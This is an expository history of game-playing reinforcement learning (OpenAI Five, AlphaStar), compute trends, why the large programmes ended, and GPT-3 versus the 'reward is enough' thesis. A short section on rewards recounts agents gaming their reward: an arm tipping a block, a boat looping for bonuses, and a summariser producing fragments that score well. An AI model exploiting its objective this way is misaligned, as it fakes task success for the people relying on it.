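OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professionals at The International, Dota's annual championship, in August 2018. OpenAI then increased its total training compute eightfold. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online, to test whether unusual tactics could beat it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, which counted as wins for the program, though players often quit because they were losing. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so at least one team won more than once. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the two games against OG, but it covers only four days and the restricted version of Dota.

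It is unclear how much the restriction to 17 heroes mattered. In early training at small scale, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. But when the team tried to expand the full-size agent to 25 heroes, it played the new ones at only about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks of training. OpenAI thought the problem could be solved, but retired the agent from competition without solving it.

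### AlphaStar's human replays and league of opponents

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind began by training a network to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by human players in the top 22%. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This imitation alone produced an agent better than 84% of ranked players.

RL then improved the agent, with the usual reward for the result of each game. This stage also used the human games. Training penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network, and in some games gave it extra reward for following a build order, the sequence in which a person had constructed the first 20 buildings and units. Both measures were meant to help the agent explore. An agent that fights well with ground troops will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and random variation is very unlikely to produce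 the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft effective.

Self-play has another problem in StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. An agent that plays only its latest self can go round such a circle without getting better. DeepMind therefore built a league of agents with different jobs:

- Main agents, which DeepMind would eventually enter against people, played themselves and frozen earlier members of the league.
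- Main exploiters played against the main agents to find weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole.

When a main agent played past members of the league, it met each opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is its win rate against that opponent and p is a positive constant. Suppose p is 1 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 100%, 90% and 50% of the time. It never plays the first, plays the second in one game out of six, and plays the third in the other five. The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and accumulated almost 900 frozen players.

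In smaller tests, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Plain self-play was nearly as strong as the mixed method, at 1,519 against 1,540, but its agents forgot much more about how to beat their past versions. Their win rate against the most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixed method. Exploiters search for flaws in the main agents during training, roughly as the adversary that beat KataGo did after KataGo was trained, so the league was an early attempt to fix self-play's vulnerability to such opponents.

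Vinyals and colleagues also measured how much each use of human games contributed.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418 and its "elite" opponent 603, so learning from scratch produced a player far weaker than a computer opponent meant for beginners. AlphaGo Zero had shown that a program can do better without human games, but that result did not carry over to StarCraft at the scale DeepMind tested. The runs used one map, one pairing of races and a limited amount of training, so they don't rule out learning StarCraft from scratch. OpenAI Five did learn from scratch, but it had a detailed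 human-designed reward and hand-written rules for some of the decisions that AlphaStar learned from replays.

### Grandmaster ranking and the limits on speed

In December 2018 a first version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. TLO was not playing his usual race. This version didn't have to move a camera around the map as people do, and the limits on its speed were loose. Packt, a technology publisher, reported that it averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than the professionals. That average can be misleading, because a program can save its actions for a battle and place each one exactly. A prototype that used the camera lost a later game to MaNa.

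DeepMind tightened the rules for the next version, and its October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), stressed that professionals had approved them. The agent had to use a camera view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw, and it looked at the game every 370 milliseconds on average.

The final version of AlphaStar played StarCraft II anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three put it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and on average it ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. Because opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, they couldn't study how it played, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that the test did not measure how well it would hold up against repeated attempts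 to exploit it.

### Strategy or fast control

If the programs won through quick and accurate handling of units, their victories show little about planning. The best evidence on this is DeepMind's experiment with AlphaStar's action limit. Halving the limit barely changed the agent's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536. Cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating to 1,145, and removing it also lowered the rating, to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that an agent with no limit spends its training perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies.

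In its ranked games as Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute, compared with 165 for human players, but it peaked at 587, compared with 1,814 for humans. Speed alone therefore can't explain its Grandmaster rating. Precision may explain part of it, since a computer doesn't misclick. TLO described AlphaStar's control as excellent and precise, but not beyond what a person could in theory achieve. He had worked on the project and co-written the paper, so his judgement was not independent.

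OpenAI Five had clear advantages over human players. It saw all the available information at every step, while people have to click through menus for some of it. Its average reaction time was 80 milliseconds in June 2018 and 217 in the final version. A typical person takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. Yet the Dota 2 commentator Blitz judged the 2018 version about average at landing the final blow on a weak enemy, which earns gold and depends on timing. That version was already beating good amateur teams, and Blitz attributed much of its strength to teamwork.

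### Understanding or practised responses

Like earlier RL programs, OpenAI Five had low sample efficiency, which TechTalks (2019) contrasted with the way people learn a game. Berner and colleagues reported that using each piece of experience two or three times, instead of about once, could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent.

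Sceptics argued that this kind of training removes bad moves one by one until the agent behaves as if it had reasoned, without understanding why its moves work. In a published game from midway through training, AlphaStar's Terran agent trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran factories can lift off and move, but the agent destroyed one and began rebuilding it on the same spot before the units could get out. A beginner who understood why the units were stuck would be unlikely to do that.

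Memorised responses alone would not have worked, because no two long games are the same. AlphaStar's main agents improved steadily against strategies that DeepMind had kept out of their training. Berner and colleagues trained small networks to predict events from OpenAI Five's memory, such as whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular tower. In the first game against OG, the predicted probability rose for two heroes as they attacked a tower and fell to zero when opponents chased them away. The memory evidently held information about the near future, but this doesn't establish that the agent used it to compare plans.

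The two sides disagree partly about what the word "understanding" means. A network that responds sensibly to thousands of unfamiliar positions has learned something general about its game, whether or not that counts as understanding. How far that knowledge extends matters more for general AI, and the trapped units suggest that it could fail even within StarCraft.

### Abilities outside the training game

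OpenAI Five's agents could handle two kinds of change, both within Dota 2. Most surprisingly, they could play on mixed teams with people without further training, even though they had trained only alongside copies of themselves. Testers said they felt supported by the agents. The agents also kept most of their skill when the publisher changed the game's rules, but they needed more training to adapt.

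AlphaStar's range was also narrow. It had a separate agent for each race. When the game's publisher replaced some of the official maps shortly before the test, DeepMind used only the four familiar maps that remained. Neither project reported its agent doing anything outside its own game. The networks' inputs and outputs were lists of heroes, units and commands, so the networks would have needed modification to attempt most other tasks.

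The training methods applied to more problems than the trained agents did. OpenAI used the same training software to teach a robot hand to turn a block, but trained a new network from scratch. Vinyals and colleagues described most of AlphaStar's techniques as widely applicable, but noted that imitation works only where many human demonstrations exist. Berner and colleagues conjectured that their approach could solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run in parallel. This conjecture doesn't cover most human work, which has no opposing team.

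## How far the large programmes slowed, and why, 2018–2021

OpenAI retired its Dota 2 agent in April 2019, DeepMind declared the StarCraft II challenge complete that October, and OpenAI closed its robotics team a year later. Training compute for game-playing systems had already peaked in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero.

### The record for training compute

In May 2018, OpenAI published an analysis of how much computation researchers had used to train well-known AI systems. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI measured it in petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

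Where possible, OpenAI estimated training compute by counting the operations a network needed for each training example and multiplying by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the chips' speed by the training time and assumed the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, but OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. Most of the growth in compute came from paying for more chips and running them in parallel. OpenAI expected this could continue for several more years.

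Some people read the trend as a forecast about general AI. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated that another three and a half years of such growth would take the largest run past 7 million petaflop/s-days, a middle estimate of the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. Reaching that figure would matter only if researchers also had an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain. Carey expected rising costs to end the trend. He thought that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that, at this rate of growth, a single experiment would cost more than the largest technology companies could afford within about four years.

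The compute used in the largest training runs grew much more slowly after 2018. In the LessWrong post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov (2021) counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten between 2015 and 2018. Staying on the old trend would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

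| System | Year | Petaflop/s-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.0058 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| DQN, one Atari game | 2013 | 0.000027 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| AlphaGo Zero, lower estimate | 2017 | 1,860 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| AlphaGo Zero, higher estimate | 2017 | more than 3,500 | more than 3 × 10²³ |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 770 | 6.7 × 10²² |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | about 700 | 6 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 3,500 | 3 × 10²³ |

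The two estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute give different dates for when it lost the record. By Carey's lower estimate, GPT-3 took the record in May 2020 with nearly twice as much compute. The higher estimate comes from the data on 123 notable systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). By that estimate, AlphaGo Zero used slightly more compute than GPT-3 and held the record for almost four years, until several larger language models passed it in the second half of 2021. The largest of these, Megatron-Turing NLG, used about four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The two estimates differ by only about a factor of two, which is within the error that OpenAI allowed for.

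AlphaStar's compute is even less certain. An early estimate, based on the assumption that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for two weeks each, was 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have put AlphaStar far above AlphaGo Zero. In the comments on the LessWrong article, alexlyzhov used DeepMind's later figures of 12 agents and 44 days and got 2 × 10²³. Another reader pointed out that this calculation confused chips with the boards that hold them, and reduced the result to 6 × 10²². If that is right, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each used less than half as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

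### Why AlphaGo Zero distorts the trend

The research group Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master out of its main trend for the largest models because most of their compute went into playing games to generate training data, which was unusual in machine learning. Language models, by contrast, train on text that already exists. The longer AlphaGo Zero run involved 29 million games, with about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, so the network may have had to evaluate about 7 trillion positions, not counting the computation spent on adjusting its weights.

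The slowdown is smaller without the two systems, but it remains. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold per year after 2018 without them and 3.3-fold with them, both below the 2010 to 2024 average of 5.3-fold. Epoch AI tentatively offers an explanation unrelated to games: developers had started with small experiments and could at first expand them cheaply, until runs of more than about 10²² operations required large dedicated clusters. The apparent standstill from 2018 to 2021 therefore results in large part from measuring growth from two exceptional projects that had used over ten times as much compute as anything before them.

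Systems built only to play games did disappear from the largest training runs. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 models trained with more than 10²³ operations. The first two were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and none of the other 79 was a game-playing system. Sixty-nine of the 81 were language models. By February 2025 the largest run had passed 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, hundreds of times AlphaGo Zero's total.

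Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend in training compute for games. Their central estimate for 13 game-playing systems was a doubling every 4.5 months, but the uncertainty range included a decline. They suggested that there may be too few systems to judge, that each game may follow its own pattern, or that nobody was pushing games forward as systematically as language and vision. The last suggestion matters most here, because researchers can't learn what more compute would do for these systems if nobody supplies it.

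### What ended, and what the owners said

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition on 15 April 2019, two days after the match against OG. OpenAI wrote that it had built a world-class program "without hitting any fundamental performance limits". It planned to keep using Dota for research on learning from less experience and on cooperation with people, but no successor of comparable prominence followed.

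DeepMind stopped at a similar point. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that DeepMind considered its benchmark met and said it had completed the StarCraft II challenge when it published AlphaStar's Grandmaster results on 30 October 2019. AlphaStar had won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, disagreed that the challenge was complete. He called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far, but thought it was vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies and not close to the level of a world champion. DeepMind had continued its work on Go until its program beat the best players in the world.

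OpenAI's robotics team had applied the Dota training software to a robot hand, which by 2019 could unscramble a Rubik's Cube in 20% to 60% of attempts. OpenAI closed the team in October 2020, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba revealed this on a podcast the following year. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes a company statement that other approaches were producing faster progress, such as RL with human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. OpenAI was moving RL to a different kind of problem, and did not present the closure as a retreat from RL.

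OpenAI later started hiring for robotics again, with pretraining at the centre of the work. IoT World Today's *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* reports that the new team's job was to train language models that also handle other kinds of input, for use in partners' robots.

In these announcements, no company said that its agents had stopped improving. Companies rarely publicise that kind of problem, so the omission is only weak evidence that the agents were still improving, and critics had been offering technical explanations for a slowdown since before the first closure.

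### The cost of experience

The best-known critique came from inside the field. Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) drew on his robotics work at Google. When people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this was right at least 70% of the time.

One of his complaints was poor sample efficiency. Rainbow, the best version of DQN at the time, needed 18 million frames of each Atari game to reach the typical human score. At 60 frames per second, that is 83 hours of play for games that most people pick up in a few minutes. Simulated robots with a handful of joints needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn simple movements, even when the program received the exact position of every joint and did not have to interpret images.

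The objection that reinforcement learning needs too much experience is much stronger for robots than for games. OpenAI conceded in 2019 that the amount of experience its methods needed could be impractical to gather outside a simulator. A thousand physical robots working day and night would take 45 years to gather the 45,000 years of experience that OpenAI Five used. But Dota 2 and StarCraft II were simulators, and the labs could afford to generate the experience. The amount required was also falling. Rainbow needed 18 million frames to reach a level of performance that took the previous record-holder 70 million, and that the original DQN had not reached after 200 million.

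Reinforcement learning's need for large numbers of samples explains why the methods were slow to spread beyond games, but not why companies with working game agents stopped training them.

### Rewards that miss their purpose

Irpan's second complaint was about the reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to collect bonus items repeatedly instead of finishing the race, because this scored more points.

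The same problem arose in language. Researchers at the software company Salesforce trained a program to write summaries and rewarded it with a standard automatic score, which compares a summary's wording with that of human summaries. This version scored the highest of those they tried, but one of its summaries ended in a string of fragments such as "In 11 races" and "And", and the researchers chose a different version.

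Rewarding an agent only for finishing the task avoids the surprises that more detailed rewards can produce, but it makes rewards sparse again. Irpan described adjusting detailed rewards as a fight that had never taught him anything.

The difficulty of designing rewards was manageable in the large game projects. Berner and colleagues reported that even the detailed reward for Dota 2 worked fairly well from the start and needed only minor changes, and they could check it against the number of games won. Tasks such as writing a good summary or running an office have no such final score. The difficulty of reward design therefore better explains why the successes did not spread to other tasks than why the projects ended.

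### Training that fails by chance

Training was also unreliable. Irpan ran one program ten times on a pendulum-balancing task, changing only the random seed. Seven runs succeeded and three failed, which counted as working by the standards of the field. In a published experiment on a harder task, about a quarter of the runs achieved almost nothing. Other researchers had found that multiplying all rewards by a constant could change the results substantially, and that two implementations of the same algorithm could perform differently with identical settings.

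Such variation slows research. A programmer whose agent fails can't tell whether the cause is a bug, a badly chosen setting or bad luck. Irpan expected to reproduce one published method in two or three weeks, but it took him six, even though one of its inventors was working in the same group. The variation also multiplies the computation needed. If a test takes a million steps, trying 20 settings with five random starts each takes 100 million.

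The large projects overcame this instability. Both of OpenAI's long Dota runs, the original and the later one from scratch, produced very strong agents. Two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and both relied on what the team had learned from many smaller experiments, but they show that an organisation with enough computers could succeed despite instability. Instability probably held back university groups more than OpenAI or DeepMind.

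### Few uses and large losses

Irpan looked for companies using deep RL in real products and found two clear cases, both at Google. One reduced the electricity used by data centres, and the other designed neural networks automatically. In many other areas, specialised methods worked better. Boston Dynamics' robots relied on classical control techniques, though people often assumed they had learned by RL. Even on Atari, an ordinary tree search easily beat DQN, though the search could run the game ahead of time and DQN could not.

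In 2019 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questioned DeepMind's spending in an essay in Wired. The company had lost $572 million in its latest financial year and more than $1 billion over three years. According to *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, a summary of the essay, Marcus suggested that the lack of a payoff made deep RL look like a dead end. He pointed to the lack of progress towards general AI and self-driving cars, and argued that the spending drew funds away from better ideas, such as methods based on cognitive science.

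Marcus's critics replied that DeepMind cost Google's parent company about 1% of its profit, and that it had also worked on protein structure, speech synthesis and the efficiency of data centres. This considerably weakens his argument from DeepMind's losses. The losses covered all the laboratory's research, so they don't measure the return on RL, let alone on games, and a long-term research group is expected to lose money. Marcus had a stronger argument about the shortage of applications, which Irpan, who wanted RL to succeed, had described in much the same way.

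Commercial pressure was greater at OpenAI. In 2019 Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in exchange for a licence to some of the company's technology. By the time the robotics closure became public, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and VentureBeat attributed the closure partly to these commercial pressures. But game-playing agents had no customers in 2017 either, and both labs had funded several, so the lack of income became decisive only when there was something else to spend the money on.

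### One skill for each training run

Irpan observed that people could easily adapt a network trained for image recognition to other image problems. RL had no equivalent. An agent that had mastered one Atari game was not expected to help with the next. OpenAI's Universe might have changed this, but he understood it to be too difficult for the methods of the time.

Agents' skills could even fail to carry over to new opponents. In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of agents to play laser tag against each other, repeating the training five times with different random starts. The agents in each pair learned to chase and shoot, but they played badly when matched with an agent from another pair, although the game and the algorithm were the same. Irpan and his colleagues saw something similar in a simple mathematical game, where their agent played very well against a perfect opponent but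 worse against one that made mistakes.

Irpan accepted that training on a wide range of environments should in principle help, and later experiments with thousands of generated worlds tested that idea. Without transfer, the compute used to train a champion at Dota 2 produced very little progress on anything else, and each new task required heavy computation again. This lack of transfer explains the closures better than sample requirements, rewards or instability, because it applies even to projects that had fully met their own goals.

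### A better use for the same money

Zaremba's account of the robotics closure is consistent with this. His team had believed it could go very far with RL and data that its own systems generated, but by 2021 he thought that pretraining delivered "IQ points" a hundred times more cheaply. He also said that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, which it lacked in robotics. He still thought the team's approach was right for a robotics company, and believed OpenAI would have continued the work if it had been one. But OpenAI wanted to build general AI, and he thought some components were missing for that goal.

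The factor of a hundred was a figure of speech. Training compute gives a firmer, though rough, comparison. GPT-3 used somewhere between slightly less compute than AlphaGo Zero and nearly twice as much, but it could attempt a wide variety of text tasks, while AlphaGo Zero could play only Go. A laboratory aiming for generality could prefer GPT-3's approach without believing that RL had failed.

This is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's choice, because one of the people responsible gave it and the timing fits. The team closed five months after the release of GPT-3. The explanation fits the Dota and StarCraft projects less well, since both ended in 2019. For those, the owners' own explanation is plausible, that they had reached the target they set themselves or come close enough. In 2020, their next target was no longer a harder game.

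One of Irpan's hopes for the field was a version of the later combination. A program could first learn quickly from examples, as the original AlphaGo did from human games, and then use RL only for the final improvement. He still saw no reason why deep RL could not work, given more time.

### From exact rewards to open-ended problems

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook, gave their account of what had gone wrong in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They called the years of the great game results the "era of simulation". They argued that agents in that era mastered closed problems, each with a single, precisely defined reward, but that this success didn't carry over to the real world, where problems are open-ended and have many rewards that are hard to define.

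Researchers largely discarded learning from experience because models trained on human text became so much more general than systems trained on games. Silver and Sutton think this sacrificed a valuable ability of such systems, to discover knowledge that no person had. Their example is AlphaZero, whose new strategies changed how people play chess and Go.

Silver and Sutton's diagnosis links the problem of rewards to the problem of transfer. An agent in a closed game never has to work out which goal matters, so it gets no practice at a skill that most human work requires. The diagnosis also explains the exceptions. They count the cooling of data centres among the period's successes. This is a practical task with real savings, but it has a clear measure, the amount of electricity used. Success seems to have depended more on whether a task had a dependable score than on whether it was a game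 or useful work.

Silver and Sutton have spent their careers on RL, and the account suits them because it blames the problems researchers chose rather than the learning method. Irpan's evidence is less favourable to the method. Even with exact rewards, agents failed against a new opponent in laser tag, and three in ten pendulum runs collapsed. Silver and Sutton also describe AlphaZero's ability to improve with larger networks, more experience and more thinking time as "potentially unlimited", a claim that can be checked.

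### Whether skill had stopped growing

The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG was trained with eight times the compute of the version that had lost to professionals in August 2018, and it won 99.9% of the games between the two. OpenAI noted that this test favoured the newer agent, because the older one had trained under earlier rules, but the result still leaves little doubt that the agent was improving.

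More systematic evidence comes from scaling studies, in which researchers train many agents of different sizes and look for a pattern. In 2021, Andy Jones did this by applying AlphaZero's method to Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Playing strength rose smoothly with training compute and levelled off only near perfect play, and larger boards required more compute by a predictable factor. An agent trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength.

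For video games there is an added difficulty, because scores can jump or stall for reasons that have to do with the game. An agent may gain nothing for a long time and then find a key that opens half the map. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) replaced the score with a quantity called intrinsic performance, the smallest amount of compute with which a network of any size can reach that score. If the cheapest route to a certain rating takes 10 units of compute, then every agent with that rating has an intrinsic performance of 10, however much its own training cost. On this scale, the results followed a simple pattern:

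I⁻ᵝ = (N₀/N)ᵃ + (E₀/E)ᵇ

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of weights in the network, E is the amount of experience, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to each environment. A smaller right-hand side means better performance. Suppose both terms start at 1 and b is ½. A hundred times more experience cuts the second term to 0.1 and the total from 2 to 1.1. Another hundredfold increase lowers the total only to 1.01, because the network is now too small to benefit much. An agent can therefore appear to have hit a ceiling when a larger network would keep improving.

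The study covered Dota 2, a set of generated video games called Procgen, and an artificial task based on images of handwritten digits. The memory component of the Dota networks ranged from about 500 weights to 134 million, the size used in OpenAI Five. Each size had only one Dota run, so chance may have affected individual points, but it would be unlikely to produce a smooth pattern over such a range. In the digit task, lengthening the period over which actions mattered increased the training needed to reach a given level of performance, but hardly changed the rate at which performance improved with scale.

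These measurements are evidence against a ceiling on skill within a game. A laboratory looking at the curves in 2019 could have correctly concluded that another tenfold increase in compute would produce a better Dota player. But the measurements provide almost no evidence about transfer, because researchers tested each agent in the environment where it had trained, or in new levels of the same kind.

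One branch of the field may have had a real scaling problem. In 2025, Seohong Park of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that Q-learning, the method behind DQN, does not yet scale to long tasks. DQN's update target is partly a guess, and because the rule picks the action with the highest estimate, the guess tends to be too high. The error then enters the target for the step before. If every step adds an error of e, the total can reach

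e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, errors can build up to 100 times the error of a single step. With the 0.9997 that OpenAI Five used at the end of its training, they could reach more than 3,000 times. Park gave methods in DQN's family up to a billion recorded steps of simulated tasks, and they still failed on the hardest ones. They did much better when he shortened the chain of steps over which errors build up. AlphaZero avoids this chain by training its value estimates on the final results of games, and PPO, which trained OpenAI Five, depends on it much less than DQN does.

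## GPT-3 and the argument over whether reward is enough, 2020–2022

More computing power had made game agents better at their own games, but it had not given any of them a wide range of skills. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights, had gained such a range from a single training run. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from web pages, books and Wikipedia.

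Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a pretrained language model to each task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 needed only a prompt. A user could write a few English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could read at once.

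With such prompts GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. The best earlier system scored 68.0%, even though it was trained for the task and could look up documents. On analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2%, while applicants averaged 57%. It got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about 10% of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 could not have memorised most of the answers.

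GPT-3 also failed at some easy tasks. It could not spell words backwards, did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. A bug had left some test questions in its training text, though Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference to most scores.

| | AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
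| Breadth | Go only | dozens of language tasks |
| Depth of skill | beyond the best human players | from guessing to the level of the best specialised systems |
| Training data | 29 million games against itself | 300 billion tokens, almost all written by people |
| Cost of a new task | a new training run | a prompt |
| Training compute | 1.6 × 10²³ to more than 3 × 10²³ operations | 3.1 × 10²³ operations |

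The low cost of using GPT-3 for a new task probably changed more minds than anything else. Brown and colleagues pointed out that users could spread the cost of training over many purposes, and that generating 100 pages of text took only a few cents of electricity.

GPT-3's breadth is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because its training text already contained translations, quizzes and sums. Brown and colleagues could not tell how much it was learning tasks from the prompt and how much it was recognising them from training. The best evidence for learning from the prompt comes from artificial tasks, such as recovering a word after a random symbol has been inserted between each of its letters. GPT-3 did this correctly 8% of the time from a description alone and 67% of the time after seeing examples.

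### How much information a reward carries

One explanation for the difference in breadth predates GPT-3. In 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and RL was only the cherry, as Analytics India Magazine recounts. LeCun later preferred the term self-supervised learning, according to Synced (2019). It means predicting one part of the data from another, as GPT-3 does with text. In a lecture, LeCun (2022) gave rough figures for how much information each method provides: a few bits for some samples in RL, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample in self-supervised learning, with video in mind.

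A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model gave an event probability p, then seeing it happen supplies log₂(1/p) bits, so a word with a predicted probability of 1/8 supplies 3 bits. The result of a Go game supplies on average

H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

where p is the chance of winning. This is 1 bit for evenly matched players and 0.47 bits when one side wins 90% of the time. The 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run therefore supplied at most 29 million bits in results, which would fit into a file of less than 4 megabytes.

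On a standard collection of text, GPT-3's predictions of the next word were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20.5 equally likely words. Each word therefore supplied log₂ 20.5, or about 4.4 bits. A token averages about 0.7 words, so the training run supplied roughly 3 bits per token and 900 billion bits in total. That is about 30,000 times as much as the Go results supplied, for a similar amount of computing. The figure is only a rough guide to what GPT-3 could learn, because some of the uncertainty in any text comes from chance, such as which name a novelist picks.

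The argument came back when developers began to apply RL to language models. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimated that RL supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward, often just success or failure. At 3 bits per token, 100,000 tokens of existing text would supply 300,000 bits, compared with one bit from a success-or-failure reward. Writing tokens one after another also uses computers less efficiently than reading existing text.

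For AlphaGo Zero, however, counting only game results leaves out the improved probabilities that its search supplied for every move. If each set of probabilities gave the network 2 bits of new information, a game of 150 moves would supply 300 bits, and 29 million games would supply about 9 billion, or 1% of GPT-3's total. Producing these extra bits took a lot of computation, because each set of probabilities required 1,600 simulations. For GPT-3, people had already done the equivalent work by writing the text.

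Shaped rewards, such as OpenAI Five's points for gold and towers, also provide more than one bit of information per game. Part of that information comes from the people who chose what to reward, so it is hard to say the agent discovered it alone.

The most important reply is that bits differ in value. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that their training gave every token equal weight, whether or not it mattered, whereas a reward always concerns success at the task. DeepMind's self-taught Go network beat a network that was better at predicting expert moves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has made the information argument himself, conceded that the bits from rewards are "very valuable". Quoting that line, the Hacker News commenter bogtog suggested that one result can also slightly adjust a hundred decisions in a hundred different contexts, which may help what the model learns to generalise.

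The amount of information an agent gets from a reward also depends on how good the agent already is. An agent that guesses among 50,000 equally likely answers gets about 0.0003 bits on average from learning whether it was right, while one that is right half the time gets one bit. The information argument is therefore strongest against learning from scratch and much weaker against RL that starts from a pretrained model.

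### The case that reward is enough

A year after GPT-3, four researchers at DeepMind defended the opposite view. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, and rewards can represent a wide variety of goals.
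2. In a rich environment, an agent needs many different abilities to earn a lot of reward.
3. Behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities.
4. A sufficiently powerful agent could learn that behaviour by trial and error.

Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places and remember them. It also needs some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels that might steal the nuts. They argued that the choice of reward hardly matters if the world is complicated enough. For example, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects would do better if it understood tides, could persuade people to help, and eventually founded a company that collects pebbles.

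This goes well beyond the reward hypothesis in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which is only about describing goals. Silver and colleagues accepted that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding an agent for grammatical sentences, but they claimed that language, perception and other abilities would emerge without such tailoring. Their evidence was AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames together from a reward for winning. Earlier Go researchers had treated these as separate problems and had struggled to combine the solutions.

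"Reward is enough" cited GPT-3 as a success but expressed doubt that predicting text could produce everything people do with language. A salesperson chooses words for their effect on the customer, and people facing a new disease may need to say things that no existing text contains. More generally, the paper argued that learning from a fixed body of data works only for problems that the data already largely solves. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine.

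### Objections and replies

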